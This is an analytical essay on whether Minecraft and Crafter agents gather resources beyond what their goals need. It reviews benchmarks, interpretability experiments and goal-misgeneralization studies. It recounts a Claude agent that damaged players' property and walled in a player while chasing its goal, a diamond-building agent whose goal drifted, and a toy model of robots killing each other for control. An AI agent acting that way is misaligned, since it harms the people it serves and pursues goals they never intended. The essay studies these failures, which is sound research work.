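A player can find the nearest ocean without collecting or crafting anything. Given this goal, an agent that gathers only what its goal requires should walk past the trees on the way, while an agent with a standing tendency to gather should stop and chop some down. A goal such as killing the dragon wouldn't reveal this difference, since both agents would start by collecting wood.

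### Measuring excess acquisition

An agent's excess acquisition of logs is

$$E(g) = N(g) - M(g)$$

where $N(g)$ is the average number of logs the agent collects in a fixed time when its goal is $g$, and $M(g)$ is the number on the cheapest route. The natural comparison is $N(\varnothing)$, the number of logs the same agent collects in the same worlds and the same time when it has no goal.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show three agents that each play for ten minutes.

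| | No goal | Find a cave (0 logs needed) | Make an iron pickaxe (4 logs needed) | Excess on the two goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 logs | 0 logs | 5 logs | 0 and 1 |
| Agent B | 8 logs | 8 logs | 12 logs | 8 and 8 |
| Agent C | 8 logs | 3 logs | 7 logs | 3 and 3 |

Agent A chops trees when it has nothing else to do, but not when it has a goal that doesn't require wood. Agent B collects its usual eight logs whatever the goal, plus any the goal requires. Agent C is in between. Its count dropped from eight logs to three, though this might only be because it spent most of its time walking.

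With the pickaxe goal alone, it would be hard to tell why agent B collected eight extra logs, since they could be fuel or spares. The cave goal needs no materials, so there are fewer ordinary reasons to collect logs. A careful player might still want torches or a sword before going underground, so the test works best in daylight, with a short time limit and a goal that ends at the cave entrance. It also works better with logs than with dirt, which a player picks up just by digging through a hillside.

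### Caves and waterfalls in BASALT

The MineRL BASALT competition, which ran in 2021 and 2022, set tasks much like this. Human judges scored the agents by comparing videos of them. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the conditions for 2022:

| Task | Materials supplied | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave without digging down to it | None needed | 3 minutes |
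| Make a waterfall and take a picture of it | Water bucket, cobblestone, stone pickaxe and shovel | 5 minutes |
| Build an animal pen in a village and fill it | Fences, gates, food to attract the animals | 5 minutes |
| Build a house that matches the village | Building materials for various village styles | 12 minutes |

Entrants could train their agents on recordings of people doing the tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) later analyzed these recordings. The 5,466 attempts at finding a cave last one minute on average, which leaves little time for gathering. In one, the player seems to ignore the task and makes stone tools. In 67 others, the player finds a cave and then looks for more caves. The researchers found these cases by checking extreme values on various measures, so they could have missed a player who chopped down a single tree. Even so, an agent that imitated these players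 well would rarely stop to gather wood.

*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) describes versions of VPT that were trained further on some of the cave recordings. In the videos, it was "not rare" for these agents to begin by chopping trees. The paper attributes this to their earlier training on getting diamonds and to the small number of cave recordings they learned from. VPT's original training on online videos, in which players usually punch trees first, could have had the same effect.

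This is the clearest case of an imitator gathering wood for a goal that doesn't need it. It looks like a habit left over from earlier training, as agent B's behavior would be. But the paper gives no counts, and these agents weren't given a goal as input. They could learn only from the recordings that they were supposed to find a cave, so they may never have learned it properly.

The same paper also tested an agent that searches the recordings for the situation most like its own and copies what the player did next. It stuck to the task much better, although it too used VPT's network, to judge which situations were alike. This suggests that the tree chopping came from the actions VPT had learned to favor, and that replacing them with the cave players' actions removed much of the problem. UniTeam's entry, which used this search method, had the best score of any entry on the cave task:

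| Player | Score for finding a cave |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.52 and 1.94 |
| UniTeam | 0.56 |
| Organizers' VPT baseline | −0.43 |
| Random actions | −1.80 |

Some of the baseline's off-task behavior was not gathering. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), it often started digging when it reached a dead end or an obstacle. It would have picked up dirt this way, but it was apparently digging to get out. In the waterfall task, it tended to empty its bucket at random places and continue exploring. According to the thesis, a full bucket and an empty one look almost the same on screen. An agent that can barely tell them apart is unlikely to be adjusting what it gathers to what it already has.

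An agent trained to imitate players might also leave trees alone because it never learned to chop them. The BASALT organizers' 2021 baseline, which came before VPT, learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) suggests this is because placing water makes up a tiny fraction of the players' actions. Chopping wood is probably just as rare in the cave recordings.

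According to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the winning team hid every action except movement when it trained the part of its agent that walks around, so that part could not learn to chop trees. The second-placed team, Obsidian, would make a better comparison with the 2022 baseline. Its agent learned from the task recordings without VPT's pretraining, so if it chopped fewer trees than the baseline, the difference would suggest how much of the habit came from VPT.

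For the competition's waterfall task, judges answered questions about whether the agent made a waterfall, how efficiently it moved, where it put the waterfall and how good the picture was. Nobody had to count the logs each agent collected, so a detour to a tree would have mattered only if it made the agent look inefficient or less human. The organizers released recordings of the agents, so someone could still count how often each one stopped for wood.

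MineDojo's creative and exploration tasks have a similar limitation. Fan and colleagues propose scoring creative tasks with MineCLIP, their video-matching model. An agent that chopped down a forest on its way to the ocean could still score well when it arrived.

### STEVE-1 under unrelated prompts

A test of STEVE-1, the version of VPT that follows instructions, comes closer to the comparison in the invented example. Lifshitz and colleagues gave it eleven goals and counted the logs, seeds and dirt it collected under each. Several goals, such as looking at the sky, exploring and swimming, need no materials. The team gave each goal ten runs of two and a half minutes each, using the same set of worlds, and compared the results with 110 runs of the early-game VPT agent without a goal.

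The STEVE-1 paper reports that the agent collected less of an item than unprompted VPT did when its goal was unrelated to that item. For example, it collected fewer logs than VPT when told to break a flower. This is what agent A would do, and it is evidence against a standing tendency to gather wood.

For dirt, however, the pattern looks different:

| Instruction | Blocks of dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
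|---|---|---|
| None (unprompted VPT) | about 0.4 or less | |
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |

The first row is calculated from two figures: the best dirt prompt produced 26.7 blocks, and Lifshitz and colleagues put STEVE-1's dirt collection at 75 times VPT's. STEVE-1 therefore seems to have collected more dirt than VPT when its goal was seeds. This is probably because players get seeds by hitting tall grass, and a few of the blows land on the ground underneath. Dirt collected this way counts as excess under the formula, but the agent probably wasn't trying to collect it.

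The drop in wood could also come from guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the goal, rather than from the policy having learned when wood is useful. Suppose the score for chopping is 2 without a goal and 1 when the goal is to go swimming, while the score for walking is 0 in both cases. These numbers are also invented. Without guidance, the agent would still favor chopping over walking by $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1. With guidance at $\lambda = 6$, the score for chopping becomes

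$$7 \times 1 - 6 \times 2 = -5$$

and the odds are now about 150 to 1 against chopping. A policy with a strong habit of chopping trees, which the goal weakens only slightly, could therefore look as though it had no such habit. Counting logs under the same prompts with guidance switched off would show how much of the drop comes from the policy itself.

When its goal clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks. This is a smaller sign that it followed the goal closely, since an agent inclined to collect blocks whatever its goal would have broken them, though guidance may have contributed here as well.

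Of the experiments described so far, this is the closest to a systematic test of excess acquisition, because it changes the goal, keeps the worlds the same and counts items. Its main weakness is that the baseline lacks STEVE-1's extra training. STEVE-1 can also act without a goal, so comparing its runs with and without one would isolate the goal's effect. Ten short runs per goal are also few for measuring something as variable as how many trees an agent passes.

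### A diamond maximizer that turned to gold

Language agents can fail in ways that look like excess gathering but have other causes. If an agent's goal changes during a task (goal drift), it may collect things that suit the new goal but were useless for the original one. An agent can also follow an instruction too literally and ignore what the person obviously wanted. Either failure could leave players with a chest of gold they have no use for, even if the agent has no tendency to hoard.

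Michael Andrzejewski observed goal drift in the hackathon project *Diamonds Are Not All You Need*. He told a language agent to produce as many diamonds as possible inside an area 100 blocks long, 100 wide and 320 high. Although the goal was to produce a material, the agent didn't need to gather any, because it acted by typing game commands. A "fill" command can turn up to 32,768 blocks into diamond, so about 100 commands would fill the area.

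The agent mined nothing and made no pickaxe. That fits the idea that tools are worth getting only when they help, but it is weak evidence. The agent had no practical way to dig, and its instructions told it to use the fill command. (Before Andrzejewski added that instruction, it had also created chests of diamonds, affected places outside the area and crashed the game.)

For its first five to ten actions, the agent placed only diamond blocks. In several trials, it started placing diamond ore around action 14. At action 22 it filled an area with gold ore, and over the next 20 actions it moved on to building a castle out of gold, glass and end stone. It never completed the original task in five attempts.

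The gold is hard to explain as resource acquisition, because it didn't help make diamonds and each gold block took a space that should have held a diamond block. It makes more sense if the agent's goal had become building something impressive out of valuable materials. The diamond ore is less clearly a departure from the original goal, because ore contains diamonds and the instructions called for more diamonds "in every way possible".

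Andrzejewski hypothesizes that the drift began by chance, when the model occasionally picked an unlikely word, such as the name for diamond ore instead of diamond block, and then treated it as part of the pattern to continue. The model could always see the original goal but only its last ten actions, so one odd choice could influence the next few, and those could influence later ones after the first had dropped out of view.

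He then added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which periodically checked the agent's actions without memory of earlier checks and repeated the goal whenever the agent strayed. All five attempts then succeeded. The reminders added no information to the agent's instructions, so their success supports drift as the explanation. If the agent had collected gold because it expected to need it, it would be harder to explain why a reminder alone was enough to stop it.

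### Claude on a shared server

The best-known stories of language agents going too far in Minecraft come from players who shared a server with them in 2024. Micael's *AI trying to play Minecraft* reposted an account by an X user called repligate, who had connected two of Anthropic's models to the game through the program Mindcraft. Opus often role-played in the chat instead of playing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet persistently pursued whatever goal it had.

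When players mentioned needing gold, Sonnet would say it was going to "maximize gold acquisition". After that they rarely saw it, but they kept falling into holes it had dug. It sometimes brought items back to a chest in their house, smashing the windows to get in and out instead of using the door. When someone told it to protect repligate, it killed nearby monsters and then tried to build a wall around repligate, who at first thought it was attacking. When repligate ran away, Sonnet followed and kept building.

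The gold is the only part of this that might be excess gathering. Players had asked for gold, so collecting it was the goal itself and would be excess only if Sonnet continued after they had enough. Repligate doesn't mention how much gold Sonnet brought back or when it stopped. The talk of maximizing may also be a paraphrase, since repligate introduces it with "it would be like".

The other incidents are different kinds of failure. The holes and broken windows were damage Sonnet caused while getting things, not extra things it collected. With the wall, Sonnet followed its instructions too literally, because the wall would have kept monsters out but also kept the player in. Any blocks Sonnet collected for the wall served the goal as Sonnet understood it.

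In another story about agents like these, a player asks for wood and the agent chops down the player's tree house. The tree house doesn't appear in repligate's account, and the story is weaker evidence than the rest. If it is true, the agent may have collected exactly as much wood as the player wanted, but from the wrong place. The model may not have chosen the place, because language agents often use tools that automatically go to the nearest block of the right kind, which could be a log in someone's wall.

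These reports are all anecdotes about a few memorable moments. They include no logs or item counts, and there is no record of what Sonnet did when nobody had asked it for anything. They show that a capable agent can be a nuisance while doing roughly what people asked, but not how often this happens or whether Sonnet collected more than it needed.

### Benchmarks that score only success

A benchmark built from players' own requests could in principle provide those counts, but *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a task only as a success or a failure. Eight experienced players gave 44 tasks to an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The tasks broke down into 216 steps, of which the agent failed 71. The paper doesn't score how efficiently the agent worked, and it lists resource cost as a future addition.

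In one of their illustrations, a player tells the agent to remember where weapons are stored, and later asks it for a pickaxe. The agent plans to go there, pick up a pickaxe and bring it back, so it needs no wood. An agent that chopped down a tree and made a new pickaxe would probably pass the same check, even though all the wood it collected was excess.

The benchmark already records the agent's inventory before and after each step, so researchers could use those records to look for leftover material. They would also have to count what the agent crafted, because wood made into a pickaxe handle would no longer appear in the inventory as wood.

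## Experiments that separate learned instrumental structure from environment design

A chest full of unused logs shows that an agent gathered too much wood, but not why. The agent might have a habit of chopping trees, a standing tendency to acquire things, or a sensible plan based on a wrong recipe. To tell these apart, researchers can change one thing about the agent's situation, without further training, and see whether it gathers differently. The table gives the predictions for five such changes, with wood as the example.

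| Intervention | Planning from the goal | Habit triggered by what the agent sees | Routine from a prompt or remembered guide | Standing tendency to acquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the wood at the start | Uses it and skips the gathering | Still chops trees it comes across | Gets wood first anyway, unless the routine includes checking the inventory | Keeps it and gathers more |
| Make wood useless | Stops gathering once it knows | Carries on | Carries on until the instructions change | Carries on |
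| Make gathering costly | Gathers the minimum or finds another route | Changes little | Changes little | Gathers less, but still more than it needs |
| Switch the goal midway | Gathers what the new goal requires | Carries on with the old sequence | Starts the new goal's routine, perhaps from the first step | Gathers as before |
| Let the agent continue after success | Stops | Carries on wherever there are trees | Stops at the end of the list | Carries on |

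The habit column covers both habits learned from milestone rewards and habits copied from human players. The two can look identical after training, so telling them apart requires comparing agents that were trained differently.

The predictions for a habit and a standing tendency are also similar in several rows. One way to separate them is to leave loose logs in an open chest where there are no trees. An agent that chops out of habit may walk past the chest because nothing there triggers the habit, while an agent with a standing tendency to acquire wood should take the logs.

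### Making wood useless

The second row has a precedent in animal research. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and tests whether it still presses the lever. The experimenter withholds food during the test because otherwise the rat could learn then that pressing is no longer worthwhile. After moderate training, rats pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food. After extensive training, they kept pressing, which suggests that the same action had become a habit.

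In a Minecraft version, the agent's goal could be to collect ten cobblestone. Normally it needs a wooden pickaxe, which takes three logs including the crafting table. The researchers change the rules so that bare hands collect cobblestone just as fast, which makes wood useless for this goal. They then count logs under three conditions. The numbers here are invented:

| | Old rule | New rule, agent doesn't know | New rule, agent knows | Share of gathering that depends on usefulness |
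|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from the goal | 3 logs | 3 logs | 0 logs | 100% |
| Habit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Remembered routine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Standing tendency | 8 | 8 | 5 | 38% |

The last column is

$$1 - \frac{N_{\text{new rule, known}}}{N_{\text{old rule}}}$$

where $N$ is the average number of logs. The agent in the bottom row collects three logs for the pickaxe and five more whatever the rule, so only three of its eight depend on whether wood is useful.

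The middle column shows that the test can't identify a planner unless the agent knows about the change, a problem that also affected the altered-recipe tests of language agents. A language agent can learn the new rule from one sentence, and researchers can check that it understood by asking what it will get if it punches stone. VPT can't read such a sentence, but researchers could train it briefly in a treeless place where punching stone works, then return it to a forest. It would have learned that it can collect stone by hand without having practiced ignoring trees.

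Habit and routine give the same counts in this test, but they should lead to different behavior if the agent starts in a desert. An agent following a remembered routine would look for a forest, while one with a habit triggered by trees would have no particular reason to.

### The villager under the leaves

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tried some interventions of this kind on VPT and examined what happened inside its network. They used a version trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. This version consistently starts by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

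In their best-known test, they replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, a computer-controlled character, dressed in brown. Invisible blocks kept the villager under the leaves. VPT went for the villager most of the time, and in roughly 30 percent of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. VPT normally checks its inventory after attacking a tree. In one run it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, which was empty.

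Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. VPT could also have simply mistaken the villager for a tree, in which case it might still have been after wood for a pickaxe. It kept punching although it was getting no wood, which is better evidence that the punching was a habit. Even this isn't conclusive, because in a run that the researchers recorded in detail, VPT gave up on the villager after a few seconds and chopped the real logs above it.

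Other tests support the idea that the sight of a tree triggers chopping:

- When VPT faces a tree at close range, the probability that it attacks is often above 99.99 percent.
- VPT can remember only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The researchers replaced that many frames with solid red while it was at a tree, which in effect erased its memory. The probability of attacking was back to nearly 100 percent within a few frames.
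- They recorded the network's activations (its internal numbers) in front of a tree and in an empty field, and took the difference. When they added three times this difference to the activations during play, VPT punched the air where there were no trees. When they subtracted it, VPT left a tree right in front of it alone.

The last test is the strongest because changing the network's internal state produces or prevents the attack. But adding the difference also stopped VPT from doing things it could do before, so the change affected much more than its response to trees.

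In the first intervention in the table, the researchers gave VPT four logs at the start. In the first episode, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. This seemingly pure habit took more than 500 further episodes to happen again. In most of the others, VPT crafted with the logs it had and carried on toward the pickaxe, as a planner would. Four logs can be enough for every tool up to an iron pickaxe, so it would be useful to know how many more it chopped in those episodes.

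The combination fits habits that depend on both the scene and the inventory: chopping when there is a tree and little wood, and crafting when there is enough wood. In ordinary play, such habits can look like a plan. VPT also uses memory to keep them in order. When Jucys and colleagues reset its memory at every frame, it struggled to chop a single log and didn't craft anything.

They also found that VPT assigns a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking a tree. When they allowed it to attack only if that probability was at least 99 percent, it left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. It then got stuck trying to dig through grass, because it rarely assigns digging a probability that high.

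STEVE-1, the instruction-following version of VPT, made a related mistake. Told to "chop trees" near a village, it instead ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This might make sense for a player who only needed wood, since the walls were wooden.

Jucys and colleagues describe their behavioral tests as anecdotes, and nearly all of them concern a single trained network. Repeating the training with a different random seed might produce an agent that ignores the villager. The tests still show that much of VPT's wood gathering depends on cues, including what the agent already holds.

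### Subgoals and plans inside other agents

Researchers look for information about subgoals with probes, small models trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. A probe might find "needs wood" even in an agent that acts out of habit and doesn't use that information. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) explains that probes identify what a network encodes, while interventions on the activations test what influences its output.

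Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks on recordings of agents visiting colored locations in a certain order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. As in VPT's first stage of training, the networks learned to predict the next action, and the recordings contained no goals or rewards. In the grid world, the researchers could still use a probe to identify which location the agent was heading for, and the probe's confidence increased as the agent's movements revealed more.

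The researchers then changed the activations $e$ halfway through the network:

$$e \leftarrow e + U_g\,e$$

They trained a separate matrix $U_g$ for each subgoal $g$. By switching these matrices on in the right order, they got the networks to complete sequences that were longer than those in training and ordered the subgoals differently. Networks trained to predict actions can thus learn subgoals that researchers can find and use, which makes it more plausible that VPT learned some too. But reaching the colored locations was the task itself, so these networks didn't have to learn that one thing is useful for getting another, as wood is for getting a pickaxe.

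*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to study the internals of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. The probes still found what appear to be plans, in the form of connected paths of squares the agent was about to visit. These paths developed over successive rounds of computation. In another environment, the agent seemed to revise large parts of its plans and consider several in parallel.

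An agent can therefore have something like a plan even if its designers never gave it a planner. DreamerV3's actor chooses each action without looking ahead through its world model. It could still have learned to represent upcoming steps, but nobody can tell from the design alone whether it has.

### What a Crafter agent's critic values

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a short tech tree. An agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health changes. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent in Crafter with PPO for 10 billion steps and studied its critic, the network that estimates future reward.

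They edited one part of the agent's observation at a time and recorded how the estimate changed. For example, they took 3,483 moments just before an agent with an iron pickaxe collected its first diamond, and made versions of each without the pickaxe, without any diamonds, and without either. They excluded cases in which the agent could immediately make another pickaxe from materials it had. The estimate was highest for the version with both the pickaxe and the diamond in 95.6 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected from a random ranking. In a similar test with a stone pickaxe and iron ore, the figure was 87.7 percent.

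This ordering could also arise if the critic assigned value to diamonds and pickaxes independently of each other. A stricter test would check whether a pickaxe adds more value when there is a diamond than when there isn't. However, Naderi and colleagues found that extra items generally lower the critic's estimate, which makes it more likely that the critic has learned what the pickaxe is for.

When inventories were swapped between early and late moments in 10,000 episodes, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate at both moments in 89.1 percent of them. This is probably because each achievement gives reward only once, so a full inventory indicates that the agent has already received most of the available reward. If the critic assigned value to items for their own sake, the late inventory would have raised its estimate.

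Sometimes this rule of thumb outweighs an item's usefulness. The critic typically gives a lower estimate for a scene with stone and a wooden pickaxe than for the same scene without the pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. Its estimates for water and food match the agent's needs more closely. In over 80 percent of cases, nearby water or a cow raised the estimate most when the agent was in poor health and thirsty or hungry.

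The critic doesn't choose the agent's actions, though, and the actor may have learned something different. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reports such a difference in CoinRun, a game where the agent had always found a coin beside the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. Testing whether Crafter's actor has also learned what pickaxes are for would require making the same edits and watching what it does.

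Naderi and colleagues' recordings also show what happens when the agent continues after success, the last intervention in the table. Once the agent has a diamond, it has little reward left to earn, and the critic's estimate of future reward drops to about zero. The agent can still earn small rewards by regaining health, but only after losing some. With its discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.1 points now and regaining them 50 steps later is a net loss of about 0.04. Walking into lava ends the episode with no penalty.

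The agent walked into lava in 78 percent of the episodes in which it had collected a diamond. This doesn't fit well with a lasting tendency to acquire resources, which should have kept it mining. But it also walked into lava in 64 percent of the other episodes, so having a diamond explains only a small part of this behavior. Almost all these deaths came when food, water or energy was very low, shortly before the agent would have begun losing health. An agent trained with a two-point penalty for dying no longer ended episodes this way, and it collected diamonds more often. An agent's behavior after success can therefore depend on a detail of the reward unrelated to gathering.

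*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) gave Crafter agents a different objective, empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. The empowerment agent quickly gathered many materials, built a crafting table and made tools. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting. Both had the same recipes, so the recipes alone don't determine how much an agent gathers. However, materials increase control almost by definition, so acquiring them is very close to what the empowerment agent was trained to do.

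### Learning a designed tech tree

These results show that environment design and learned instrumental structure are compatible explanations. Crafter's designer made the iron pickaxe useful by requiring it for collecting diamonds. The agent learned to treat it as useful, since the critic learned to assign a higher value to a diamond when the agent has an iron pickaxe. That valuation is learned instrumental structure even though the designer set the requirement.

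Success in Minecraft is weak evidence that an agent has learned instrumental structure, because the tech tree leaves so few options that any successful agent will look instrumental. A program that always chops three trees would succeed without any knowledge of what wood is for, and the environment's design and the programmer's instructions would fully explain its behavior. But some agents do learn part of the recipe structure from its consequences during training. DreamerV3, for example, gathers logs and cobblestone that earn it no points.

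The two explanations also call for different experiments. Researchers can find out how much depends on design by changing the recipes and training a new agent. To find out what a particular agent has learned, they have to change the recipes after training and make sure that the agent has evidence of the change.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, built altered versions of Crafter that are suited to both. In one, an agent can collect diamonds with its bare hands and needs two of them for a crafting table. Diamonds, normally the end of Crafter's tech tree, thus become an early material like wood. The table shows the average rewards in Crafter and in this world:

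| | Ordinary rules | Altered requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained separately in each world | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4 reasoning one step at a time | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 with a library of successful plans | 8.0 | 1.5 |

DreamerV3 still earned most of its usual reward, so the same algorithm can learn new requirements when the designer changes them. Because it trained from scratch in each world, its score can't show whether an agent would give up gathering habits it had already learned.

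The language agents had to adapt with much less experience. The one with a library of plans lost the most, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is partly because it stored only successes, which made it hard to work out the real rules. In another world, which also had altered survival rules, telling the step-by-step agent the new rules raised its reward from 1.5 to 4.9, so much of its trouble had come from not knowing them.

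Other researchers change the rules after training to see how well agents adapt. In *NovGrid* (2022), a yellow key stops working and a blue one opens the door instead. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) uses a grid world inspired by Minecraft in which agents tap trees for rubber to make a pogo stick. A new kind of tree then appears, and the agent can get rubber only by placing its tap there. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that a trained policy will probably fail if a door that used to be unlocked now needs a key.

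An agent can recover from such a change without dropping a useless subgoal. For example, it may still pick up a yellow key it doesn't need before finding the blue one and opening the door. An agent that stops gathering wood might also have lost the ability to do it, rather than dropped the subgoal, if it plays badly in general after the change. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) found that standard agents do badly when the numbers of objects in Crafter change after training.

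### Gathering that outlives its usefulness

A convincing demonstration would start with an item that was useful in training but earned no reward itself. The experimenter would then make the item useless and ensure that the agent can see or remember evidence of the change. If the agent still plays competently but keeps collecting the item more often than chance, at the expense of its goal, its tendency to collect the item has persisted after the item stopped being useful.

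*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports a very similar experiment in a small grid world. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. In training, episodes lasted only 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was a good policy.

The researchers then let episodes run for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed, which left it with fewer apples, even though it could see the whole grid and that no monsters remained. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone. The first agent's preference for shields was only partial, since it still collected some apples.

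Keys and Chests, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, shows the same thing with a resource. An agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth getting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

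*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training may not correct an agent that values keys for their own sake. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent behaves almost like one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, its long detours make the difference obvious. Training only on the first kind of maze therefore does little to teach the agent which goal is right.

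Another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds partially tests the third intervention, making gathering reduce the agent's reward. The agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually destroyed all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Chopping was the goal here rather than a means to it, so the result shows that the agent adjusted slowly as chopping did more to reduce its later reward, not that it kept pursuing a subgoal that no longer served its goal.

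An agent may also keep collecting an item because it is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a map of a grid world from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, and judged whether the model's moves made sense given that map. In a test like Keys and Chests, the same method could help show whether an agent that collects spare keys has misread the maze.

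Studies have found agents that keep gathering items that are no longer useful, but only in small grid worlds and for particular items. In the shield experiment, more varied training was enough to prevent this. None of these agents showed a general tendency to acquire items, which would have to extend to items that had never been useful to them. In Minecraft, the nearest case is the VPT agents that chopped trees when they were supposed to be finding caves, but they may never have properly learned the new goal.

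Researchers could run a close copy of the shield experiment in Minecraft. They could train an agent to gather apples in a world with monsters, without rewarding it for weapons, until it regularly made swords to defend itself. They could then switch the game to Peaceful difficulty, which removes the monsters, give the agent time to notice, and count how many swords it still makes.

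## Whether Minecraft's economy is a fair model of real-world resource acquisition

If an agent stopped making swords once the monsters were gone, that would show that it gathers resources for a reason in Minecraft, where the developers decided what wood and iron are good for. How far this result would apply to agents elsewhere depends on how closely Minecraft's economy resembles the real one. Some differences make gathering look more convergent in the game than it would be outside it, and others make it look less so.

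### Seven differences

| Minecraft | Outside the game | How convergence looks in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes route most items through wood | Most goals have several routes | Stronger |
| Few other owners | Someone already owns most useful things | Stronger for gathering, weaker for competing |
| A dead player comes back | Destruction is usually permanent | Weaker |
| No law, and no shutdown that a player could resist | Courts, owners and operators | Stronger for gathering, weaker for resisting shutdown |
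| Better tools soon stop adding options | Money and computing power stay useful for longer | Weaker |
| No money that buys everything | Money buys most goods and services | Weaker |
| Goals come from a menu of items | Many goals need no new materials | Stronger |

Crafting recipes probably account for the largest difference between Minecraft's economy and the real one. In the real world, someone who wants a stone wall can buy one, hire a mason or borrow tools, while a Minecraft player who wants stone needs a pickaxe and therefore wood. Arbital compares predicting convergent subgoals to predicting that a strong chess program will win without knowing its moves. In Minecraft we can often also predict an agent's first step, such as gathering wood, but outside the game we might expect an agent to want resources without knowing which ones.

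The lack of owners in Minecraft makes resources easier to acquire, but it also removes some reasons to acquire them. A player needs only time to harvest a wild tree, whereas timber outside the game usually has an owner, so an agent has to pay, ask or steal. A lone player also lacks the reasons to acquire things that rivals would create. In *Toy model*, once several robots compete, even the one that wants to keep weaker agents safe would kill one of them to get its remote control.

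Death has such minor consequences in the game that survival looks less valuable than it would elsewhere. The dragon team used death as a quick way out of the End. An agent would have more reason to make armor and store food in hardcore mode, where death is permanent, so results under the ordinary rules underestimate both self-preservation and the gathering that supports it.

Nothing an agent can collect in Minecraft would stop researchers from ending the run, so it can't acquire resources as protection against being shut down. The game has no penalty for taking too much, but researchers could add one, such as a tax on every log after the fourth. Agents in Altera's simulations have already voted on tax reforms, according to OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own*. *For the Trees* (McDonald, Simon and Earl, 2026) discusses "ecomodding", which means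 modifying games to add or strengthen environmental content. A modification that made felled forests slow to recover would make the effects of gathering wood more like those in the real world.

Real-world money is a more general resource than any item in Minecraft, and an agent with access to it might take much longer to have enough. An iron pickaxe collects every common ore, so a player gains little from a better one. Emeralds buy only what a particular villager sells, while money buys tools, labor, transport and most other things. Money also doesn't fill an inventory, and it doesn't disappear five minutes after its owner dies, as dropped items do in Minecraft.

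Minecraft benchmarks favor goals that involve obtaining or using an item, whereas many requests people make of software agents, such as summarizing a report, come with everything the agent needs.

Whether Minecraft is a fair model depends on the claim being tested. More goals depend on one particular material in Minecraft than in the real world, where an agent might have more reason to stay in operation or to acquire something that helps with almost everything.

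### What carries over

Other features of the game are realistic. Real manufactured goods also depend on long chains of earlier products, and the early products have many uses. In Minecraft, iron can be made into a bucket, a hoe or a sword. A real general-purpose tool such as a computer has even more uses than a pickaxe.

Minecraft also reproduces scarcity when many agents share a supply, as when the Civ50 agents felled the trees around their starting point. If a forest holds 500 logs and each agent wants 12, there is plenty for one agent, but fifty agents want 600, so some go short even though each agent's demand is modest and fixed. This problem can't appear in an experiment with a single agent in a fresh world.

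Claims about convergence are always about a kind of environment, one where most goals give an agent reason to get the same few things. It makes no difference whether a developer or physics created that environment. Minecraft agents may collect wood only because the developers wrote recipes that require it, but that is not a reason to reject the game as evidence. An agent that runs on a computer needs electricity for almost any goal, even though nobody designed the world that way.

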